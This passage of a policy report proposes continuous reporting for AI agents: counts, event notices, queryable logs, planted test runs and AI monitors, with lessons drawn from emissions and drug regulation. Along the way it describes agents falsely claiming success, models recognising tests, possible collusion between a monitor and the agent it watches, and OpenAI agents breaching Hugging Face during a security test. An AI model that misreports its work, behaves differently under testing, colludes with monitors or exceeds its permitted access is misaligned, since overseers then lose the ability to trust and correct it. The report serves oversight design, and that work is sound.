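NHTSA's crash reports, by contrast, omit mileage and carry no fixed penalty per crash, yet they led investigators to Avride's faulty lane changes. The four conditions therefore seem to matter most for reducing a harm that the regulator already understands. To find a new harm, the regulator needs people who notice odd events and investigators with time to follow them up.

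### Five ways to game the data

| What someone manipulates | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Banks shrink just before the quarter ends | Measuring every day, or on secret random days |
| Category | Drug makers report a reaction under a milder term | Reading a random sample of the full records |
| Threshold | Chinese cities report pollution just below the cut-off | Looking for a pile-up of readings beside the limit |
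| Gap | Chinese cities could leave out the dirtiest hours | Counting missing hours and charging for them |
| Sensor | Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors | Comparing readings with an instrument they can't reach |

Misreporting whether a limit was met can hide most violations. When Gujarat's factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particle pollution. The true figure was 59%, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues.

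A charge on every ton removes much of the temptation, because the hundredth ton costs as much as the first. Bengt Holmström makes a similar point about sales bonuses in his Nobel lecture (Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*). If a bonus depends on a monthly target, a salesperson who has met it may delay the next sale until the following month, whereas a fixed commission on every sale gives no reason to wait.

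It is harder to prove that any one site times its pollution to avoid monitoring. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that intermittent monitoring had led to under-reported air pollution. Oil & Gas Watch reported that nearly 36% of the sites that monitored less often than daily had worse average air on days when their monitors were off, although the inspectors said this did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site. Chance alone would make the air at least slightly worse on those days at about half of all sites, so the 36% means little unless the inspectors counted only clear differences. The satellite evidence in *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) is stronger because the difference between monitored and unmonitored days grew when a city was at greater risk of breaking federal limits.

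*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) uses local governments' own air-quality alerts to look for deliberate gaps in monitoring. An alert shows that officials expect bad air, so if monitors are unusually likely to be off on those days, ordinary breakdowns are a poor explanation. A regulator of AI agents could similarly check whether an operator's logs tend to fail just after a risky software update.

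Some misleading data involves no manipulation at all. Honda reported fewer crashes than Tesla partly because its cars sent it less information.

### When measuring one task harms another

An honest firm can also respond badly to measurement. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way might work harder at teaching the basic skills on the test but spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test can't measure.

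Suppose an AI company employs a safety engineer who is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She spends 20 hours closing reported incidents, which the company can count, and 20 hours searching for unnoticed ones, which it can't. Each task is worth little without the other, so suppose the value of her week is the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other, or 20 × 20 = 400.

The company now pays a bonus for every incident she closes. In an extreme case, she works 50 hours and spends all of them closing incidents, so the value is 50 × 0, or 0. If she kept working 40 hours and moved only ten of them to closing incidents, the value would be 30 × 10, or 300, which is still lower than before.

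Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best if the two tasks compete for the same attention and the unmeasured one is essential. The argument weakens if doing one task helps with the other. For example, if closing incidents taught the engineer where to search, rewarding closures could improve both tasks.

This is consistent with the results from Surat, where the monitors measured the particle pollution that the market was meant to reduce. A count of reported incidents covers much less of what a regulator of AI agents cares about.

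Holmstrom treats manipulation as another task that competes with useful work. At the American bank Wells Fargo, some branch managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties.

The same reasoning shows why heavy fines can backfire. Suppose each incident does €10,000 of harm. Preventing one incident costs an operator €1,000, preventing a second costs another €2,000, and so on. Hiding incidents costs the same. The operator prevents or hides an incident whenever doing so costs no more than the fine. The table gives the harm avoided minus what the operator spends on prevention and hiding.

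| | Fine of €5,000 | Fine of €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding is as cheap as prevention | Prevents 5, hides 5: gain of €20,000 | Prevents 10, hides 10: loss of €10,000 |
| Hiding costs €20,000 per incident | Prevents 5, hides none: gain of €35,000 | Prevents 10, hides none: gain of €45,000 |

Doubling the fine helps only when violations are hard to hide, so a regulator should have a way to check reports before it attaches large penalties to them.

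### What is harder with agents

A ton of sulphur dioxide is much the same whichever power station emits it, but an unauthorized deletion might remove a scratch file or a patient's records. A count of such actions would therefore mean very little. Rao and colleagues point out that standard measures are hard to set because the right one depends on how a company uses its system. A regulator could still count narrower things, such as money that an agent moved without permission.

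Smokestack data raises few privacy concerns, but agents' records can contain medical questions, passwords and private letters. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, because the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. Some companies have also promised business customers that they won't share such records. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. That seems right for the content of requests, but less so for counts of payments or errors.

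Agents also change more quickly than drugs. A drug's active ingredient can stay the same for decades, so reports have time to accumulate. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 20,000 runs, and a small company runs it 5,000 times a week. After four weeks the company should expect about one error. If it then switches to a new model, the count starts again before reaching the three cases that the usual rule of thumb for drug signals requires. A company with millions of runs a day wouldn't have this problem, but regulators would have to combine records from many smaller companies, whose agents may differ in their tools and instructions.

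A power station controls both its boiler and its monitor, whereas an agent may depend on several companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that customers may not know those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when several companies' products are combined. The paper proposes keeping the regulated user mainly responsible and giving the other companies a share of responsibility that reflects their knowledge and control. This is fair but makes automatic fines difficult, because somebody has to work out the shares first. Borders add another problem. In Ansari's example, a request starts in one country and goes to a provider based in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third, on chips from a manufacturer in a fourth.

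Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, as Rao and colleagues noted in 2026.

### What is easier with agents

An agent's actions are already digital, so recording them should cost much less than putting an instrument in a chimney.

Investigators can also replay part of an agent's run many times, which they can't do with a fatal car crash. To learn why the travel agent charged Maya twice, they could give the same model the same conversation, with the same missing reply from the payment company, and run it 100 times in a test system. If it paid again in 30 runs, they would know that the fault was common. They could then change the instructions and run it another 100 times to compare.

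A replay needs the original content, which privacy rules may have required the company to delete, and the exact version of the model, which the developer may have retired. Websites may also have changed since the original run. Agents don't always respond the same way twice, so one harmless replay is weak evidence that the original run was harmless.

Other companies often hold matching records, including the cloud company that hosts a model. Google's cloud service, for example, keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's own policy (Ansari). A developer could not erase Google's copy by deleting its own. This safeguard covers only models that run through such a service, and Anthropic took more than 60 days to notice the false police tip.

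### Finance, medicines and aviation as models

Experts often compare AI with nuclear weapons when they discuss how to verify international agreements. Ansari thinks this comparison suits the training of AI models, which takes place in a few large facilities, better than their everyday use. Ansari proposes three other comparisons for everyday use.

Ansari considers the system against money laundering the closest parallel to overseeing AI agents. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, regulators adjust the thresholds over time, and more than 200 jurisdictions follow broadly shared rules. This shows that private intermediaries can monitor huge numbers of small events, and cloud and payment companies could do the same for agents. But Ansari offers evidence that the system is feasible but none that it has reduced crime. Banks also have decades of experience recognizing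 laundering, while nobody has a comparable list of the ways agents fail.

Medicines are a good model for monitoring a product after its release, when most problems are minor and a few are severe. Ansari is only partly right, however, that a regulator can reduce its dependence on a dishonest company by running the reporting system itself. The FDA owns its database, but most reports still reach it through drug makers. Doctors' ability to report directly to the FDA is a stronger protection, but an AI agent's users may have nothing unusual to report.

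Ansari takes two ideas from aviation, keeping reporting separate from blame and keeping investigators separate from both regulators and airlines. The Hugging Face breach supports the case for separate investigators, since OpenAI itself chose which week the outside researchers would examine. Protection from blame might also encourage companies to report near misses, as long as it doesn't cover deliberate concealment. But unlike a plane crash, an agent's mistake can go unnoticed, and independent investigators can't examine it until somebody finds it.

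Ansari acknowledges that none of these models fits exactly and that the choice of institutions is still open. The comparison mostly covers how each system is organised, with little on whether it changed anyone's conduct. It also leaves out smokestack emissions monitoring, where the evidence of results is better. For harms that a regulator can count, such as money moved without permission, the Acid Rain Program may be a more useful model than those from finance, medicines or aviation.

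## How continuous reporting for frontier agents could be built

The reporting rules for frontier developers mostly concern rare disasters, and none of them sets a machine-readable format. A fuller system could combine routine counts of what agents do, automatic notices of certain events, detailed logs that companies keep and regulators can query, and checks by outsiders. This design draws on the better features of the older regimes. Several organisations have proposed parts of it, but the whole is not any organisation's plan. The fields and deadlines below are illustrative, and "operator" means the company that runs the agent.

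| Part | Sample fields | How often | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Operator's code, agent and model version, type of task, runs, payments, money moved, deletions, share of actions that a person approved first, hours without logs | Weekly, with a figure for each day | The regulator of the operator's industry |
| Event notices | Type of event, when it happened, when software flagged it, when a person confirmed it, the agent's limits, what it did, who was affected, related alerts | Within 24 hours, with a fuller report after 15 days | The regulator and the affected organisation |
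| Logs | Every step, with the tool, recipient, amount, authorization and a reference to the content | Recorded continuously and kept for two years | Nobody by default, but regulators can send queries |
| Outside checks | Planted test runs and how many the operator caught, mismatches with other companies' records, downloads of agent tools | Monthly, on dates the operator doesn't know | The regulator, with a public summary |

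Frontier developers' internal agents don't belong to any regulated industry, so data on them would go to the EU's AI Office or its equivalent elsewhere.

### Counting what agents do

Suppose Maya's travel company reports that its booking agent made 9,000 payments last week, worth €2.1 million, that customers approved 97% of them in advance, and that two hours of logs are missing. The figures contain nothing about Maya, but if 20 customers complain about double charges, the regulator can calculate that this is one payment in 450. Drug safety and crash reports don't allow this calculation because they don't include a total to divide by.

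The idea of collecting such figures predates the recent spread of agents. In 2024 Stein and colleagues listed data that governments could start requesting from AI companies, including total use, use by industry and region, downtime, how often applications let a model use tools, and how many accounts the company closed for misuse. They noted that Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to supply figures. Most items on the list measure how much people use AI, so a regulator of agents would also need to count what the agents did.

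Stein and colleagues also warned that reporting misuse figures may encourage companies to detect less misuse. Counts of payments and deletions are safer in this respect because an operator can't reduce them by looking less carefully, but counts of errors need an outside check.

Counts are most useful when a regulator combines them across companies. Suppose 40 lenders use the same model and each averages one serious error a week, until an update doubles the error rate. A lender that sees two errors will probably ignore them, since two or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of ordinary weeks. The regulator sees 80 errors instead of 40, an increase that would almost never occur by chance.

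*The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), similarly points out that when a widely used model changes, harm may build up across the market while each firm sees only faint signs of it. It recommends that the FCA consider moving from periodic reports towards continuous, event-driven data, starting with the biggest risks.

Companies may object that the counts reveal trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a startup's weekly payments. The regulator could keep each company's figures confidential and publish only industry totals, after a delay. But complete secrecy would go too far. Stein and colleagues cite cases in other industries where full confidentiality brought commercial interests into conflict with public safety, so error rates for large operators should probably be public.

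Small firms have a stronger complaint about cost. A ten-person company can't run a reporting department, but the platform that hosts its agent could produce the counts from traces it already records. The FCA review suggests simpler interfaces and longer transition periods for smaller firms. A regulator could also exempt operators below a certain number of runs, except those whose agents handle medical records or move money, since even a small company's agent can empty a customer's bank account.

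### Notices that don't wait for a disaster

An event notice needs a definition that covers harms nobody has thought of yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a simple definition based on effects, which includes both real-world harm and near misses. But software can't easily recognise a near miss, because doing so means judging what could have happened.

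Software can automatically send a notice of events that need no human judgment, such as an agent leaving its permitted addresses or exceeding a customer's limit. Other events, such as an agent deceiving its operator, need a person to confirm them first. In both cases, the deadline should run from when software raises the alert. If it runs from when staff understand what happened, an operator that investigates slowly gets more time.

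After the summer's incidents, the research group GovAI made seven recommendations in a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The right-hand column applies each one to the Hugging Face breach.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI would have had to report agents reaching the internet in May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The duty would clearly have included a security test of an unreleased model |
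| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI would not have chosen which week outsiders examined |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's agents within hours |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could count on finding records of the earlier warnings |
| Pilot legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to wait for certainty |
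| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | Somebody outside OpenAI could have questioned the restart on 7 July |

Only the recommendation on near misses would have required a report before the break-in, while the one on attribution would have helped most afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI explained it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the case as evidence for stronger duties to share information.

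Legal protection is harder to design. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and colleagues, explains why companies might prefer not to know what their AI is doing. Careful monitoring creates evidence against a firm, which must then act on it, whereas a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. If a bank finds bias through monitoring that its financial regulator requires, that finding could also put it in breach of data protection law and the AI Act.

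A reasonable compromise would reduce the penalties for a violation that the operator reports promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. It should not protect an operator that ignored its own alerts for weeks. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a 2024 paper, describes another incentive for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. This would give them a reason to keep reporting after public attention had faded, but somebody would have to judge whether they were acting in good faith.

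California trusts developers to design their own safety practices, while giving public bodies ways to verify what they claim. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* explains the reasoning. But the advocacy group ARI had already argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

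The summer's incidents mostly support ARI's criticism, since the public learned of them from companies, researchers and government testers rather than through California's reporting system. Carnegie's writers accept part of the criticism and say that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Their advice may be influential because one of them now works at the state office that receives the reports. Another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI.

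### Logs that stay with the company

The most serious objection to collecting agents' records is that it could let the state watch what people do. Full logs should therefore stay with the operator, and the regulator should query them there, as the FDA does through Sentinel.

Even totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose a regulator asks how many of the travel company's customers suffered a double charge, then repeats the question without the people in Maya's house. If the answer drops from 12 to 11, the regulator has learned that somebody in the house was charged twice. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because both groups are large. Adding a small random error to each answer helps. An error of up to 3 in either direction makes it hard to tell 12 from 11 but barely affects a count of 12,000. The operator must also limit repeated questions, because the errors would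 average out if the regulator asked often enough.

AI companies can also summarise what users do without having staff read the conversations. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few users. A regulator could use such summaries to learn that many people had started using agents for benefit claims, even if its standard list of tasks had no category for this. The summaries are less useful for finding rare harms, which are likely to be in the discarded groups.

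Investigators will sometimes need the content of a particular run, and access to it should require a specific reason and independent approval, as a police search does in most democracies. A later government might want to use the logs for something else, such as finding illegal immigrants, so the law should list the permitted purposes and require the regulator to publish how many queries of each kind it makes.

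*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* goes further, arguing that human reviewers will need real-time access to logs and possibly the authority to suspend a system. Real-time access to the bare trace could be useful for the riskiest agents, such as those that trade shares. But real-time access to the content would amount to the surveillance that critics fear, and there would be far too much for people to read.

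British financial rules already contain a model for such access. A firm that outsources important work must ensure that it, its auditors and the FCA can inspect the supplier's data and premises, and suppliers have responded with contracts written for the financial industry. The same method could reach a foreign model developer through its British customers, without a new law that the developer's government might resist.

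A central store of every agent's logs would be a major target for hackers. If the logs stay with thousands of operators, no single theft exposes them all. Someone who took over the regulator's account could still query every operator, so operators should return only totals unless a second official approves the request. Event notices may also describe unfixed weaknesses, so the regulator should store the notices separately and delay publishing the technical details.

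All of this depends on operators recording the right things, and the most important field missing from agents' traces is who authorized an action. The FCA review proposes that people give their agents structured, verifiable mandates that set out what the agent may do, the limits on it, and how to cancel the permission. Maya's mandate would allow Trip Booker to spend up to €250 on one flight to Lisbon by Friday. Software could then compare each payment with the mandate.

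Britain has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank that receives a request from an agent can't reliably tell which company operates it. The review warns that card networks and technology companies are setting their own incompatible standards. It favours developing a common standard through Open Finance, an existing FCA project on sharing financial data, but says agents may become widespread before that standard is ready.

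Software companies have started to sell tools for keeping such evidence. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a product made by the company where most of them work. It adds fingerprints to OpenTelemetry traces and sorts the traces by the relevant articles of the AI Act. The resulting log can still be incomplete, as can any sealed or signed log.

### Finding 100 harmful runs among 100 million

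Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose agents make 100 million runs a day and 100 of them are harmful. The detector catches 99% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second filter then checks the flagged runs, keeping 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
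| All runs | 100 | 99,999,900 | One in a million |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | About 100,000 | One in 1,000 |
| Kept by the second filter | 94 | About 1,000 | One in 12 |

If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, checking the 1,094 that remain would take about 23 people working eight hours a day. Without the second filter, it would take about 2,100 people. However, the second filter also causes the system to miss five more harmful runs a day.

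This calculation assumes that the second filter's mistakes are independent of the detector's. In practice, almost any software will flag an agent that a security firm uses to attack its client's website. If such cases make up a tenth of the false alerts and the second filter removes none of them, about 10,900 false alerts remain, and reviewing them takes about 230 people instead of 23.

Correlated errors also let more harmful runs go undetected. The second filter can't catch harmful runs that the detector missed, because it only receives the runs that the detector flagged. An operator could instead apply two detectors to every run and investigate anything that either one flags. If each misses 10% of harmful runs and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the two detectors are versions of the same model and miss the same runs, 10% still get past.

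OpenAI seems to take this problem seriously. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, evidently from the company, writes that it checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. The commenter agrees that OpenAI has to watch for collusion between the monitor and the agent. Models from different developers would probably make less similar errors, but competitors may not want to see each other's logs.

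Operators can also increase the share of alerts that are true by checking only riskier actions. Suppose 1 million of the day's runs move money, and 60 of the 100 harmful runs are among them. The same detector would raise 59 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones from these runs, nearly as good a ratio as the two filters achieved. But the operator would need some other way to find the other 40 harmful runs.

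### How well AI reads logs today

Detectors in published tests are much less accurate than the one in this example. The best detector tested in *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In that test, 8.1% of runs were rogue, which the paper calls a realistic rate, and 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. If there were 100 million runs a day and one in a million was harmful, the same judge would catch about 95 harmful runs a day and raise about 5.6 million false alerts.

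OpenAI's automated review of its own coding agents gives more reason for optimism. Across tens of millions of runs, only about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Many of those came from deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 20,000 runs, so 100 million runs a day would produce no more than about 5,000 alerts, which a large team could check.

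However, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an even better record. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many real problems its monitor misses. The monitor scored perfectly on one test involving sabotaged code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real monitoring. Operators should therefore have to report both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, the two measures used in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors.

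A regulator could estimate what share of harmful runs the detector misses by secretly planting fake ones. It could arrange for 200, such as an agent paying a made-up supplier from a test account, and count how many the operator reports. If the operator reported 180, the true detection rate for that kind of harm would probably be between 86% and 94%. Power stations test their monitors in a similar way, with gas of a known concentration. This method measures only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant, but checking a random sample of runs won't reveal the miss rate at all. If the detector caught only half of the 100 harmful runs, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged runs would have about one chance in 200 of including any of the 50 it missed.

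AI judges also have trouble detecting when agents wrongly report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined nearly 12,000 runs in two sets of simulated tasks. In one set, agents claimed success in 3% to 48% of failed runs, depending on the type of task. Simple programs that look at which words appear in the log found four to eight times as many false claims as the best AI judge for the same amount of human checking, and were thousands of times faster.

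Newer models may judge better, but the result suggests operators shouldn't assume the most sophisticated monitor is the best one. For high-stakes uses, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends checking the agent's claims against what happened. In Maya's case, this means asking the airline whether she has a ticket and the payment company how many times it charged her.

### Who would supervise the supervisors' software

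All of this needs people who understand AI agents, and regulators have few of them. The FCA review proposes giving supervisors their own agents to sort firms' submissions, compare evidence with the rules, draft requests for information and point out unusual results. People would still make the decisions. Under the proposal, the FCA's agents could prepare an action for a supervisor to approve, but should not act while the supervisor merely observes.

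This limit is sensible but hard to maintain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that people who review AI recommendations may start to approve them without thinking. A supervisor with 200 drafts to approve each day could hardly avoid this. The regulator's software may also miss the same problems as the agents it oversees, especially if both use the same model. Regulators should probably plant test cases to check their own staff and software as well as the companies.

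The review asks whether agents at the FCA and at firms would need machine-readable data to communicate widely, or whether proceeding case by case would be safer. A language model can read an untidy report, but it can't add up firms' figures for "unauthorized payments" unless the firms say what they counted.

Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators can acquire enough expertise. They suggest that only the staff of major AI providers may have it, so regulation might require the providers to look for risks across the whole system. Expertise alone isn't enough, though providers know their models best. OpenAI's staff saw three warnings before the Hugging Face breach and let the tests continue. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, although the paper also argues for bringing AI suppliers under regulation.

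A shared team of public experts would be a better solution. Few regulators could hire 20 specialists in AI agents, but the regulators of banks, medicines and power stations could all use the same team. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has worked with the Bank of England, is already close to this.

### Measuring agents from outside

Regulators can learn a surprising amount without asking any operator for data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools for AI agents that use the Model Context Protocol. Developers published them between November 2024 and February 2026, many on public websites. Merlin Stein, who also co-wrote the 2024 monitoring proposal, did this work at AISI. Stein used software to sort the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or act on something, and used download counts as a rough measure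 of use.

Tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Most were for fairly ordinary work such as editing files, and software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Payments were more worrying. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* found that the number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many handled cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse. AISI tested the method with Britain's financial authorities, who could use it to decide which kinds of payment agents to examine first.

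Public tools can also give regulators early warning. Somebody published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. A regulator that saw thousands of downloads of a tool for filing insurance claims would have time to prepare before large companies offered one.

The method can't show what agents did, because a company might download a tool once and use it a million times, or download it every day and never use it. Stein had download figures for only about a quarter of the tools, and companies' private tools don't appear at all. The results are good evidence of a trend but can't replace operators' own counts.

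Outsiders can also inspect the tools for security problems. The security company Island scanned 475,865 of them and flagged 49% of the packages, according to Mitchell (2026), *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*. The flags were warning signs, not confirmed weaknesses, and Island has an interest in finding them.

Outside measurement matters most for agents that no provider can see. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law for covering only models that took a lot of money and computing power to train. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want rules based on how independently an agent acts, where it works and which tools it has. They also want reports from the whole supply chain,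 common standards, and shared systems that make reporting cheaper.

Basing the reporting duty on what the agent does would solve part of the problem. The travel company would have to report its payments whichever model it used, so it could not avoid the duty by switching to a free one. Nobody would have to report on a powerful model that only summarises documents. But a criminal who releases a worm would not report it under any rule.

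The victims might file a notice. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and a hospital or bank could also detect an attack by an agent whose owner is unknown. If victims could use the same notice form as operators, software could compare their reports and find the same worm in several places. The form would need to let victims leave the operator's name blank.
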